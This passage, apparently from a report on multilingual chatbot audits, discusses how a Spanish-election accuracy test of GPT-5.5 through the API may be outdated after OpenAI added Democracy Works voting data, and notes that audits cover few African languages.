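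The Spanish election results may already be out of date for the same reason. In October 2026, four months after that test, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had started using voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works "across languages" (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). De la Fuente and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through the API, which may lack safeguards that the app has, so repeating their test through the API might not detect the improvement.

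These audits cover news, elections and mental health, mostly in widely spoken or European languages. Twi is the only African language in any of them, and the researchers who tested it counted links. None of the audits gives an accuracy figure for a chatbot in Bengali, Swahili or Hausa.
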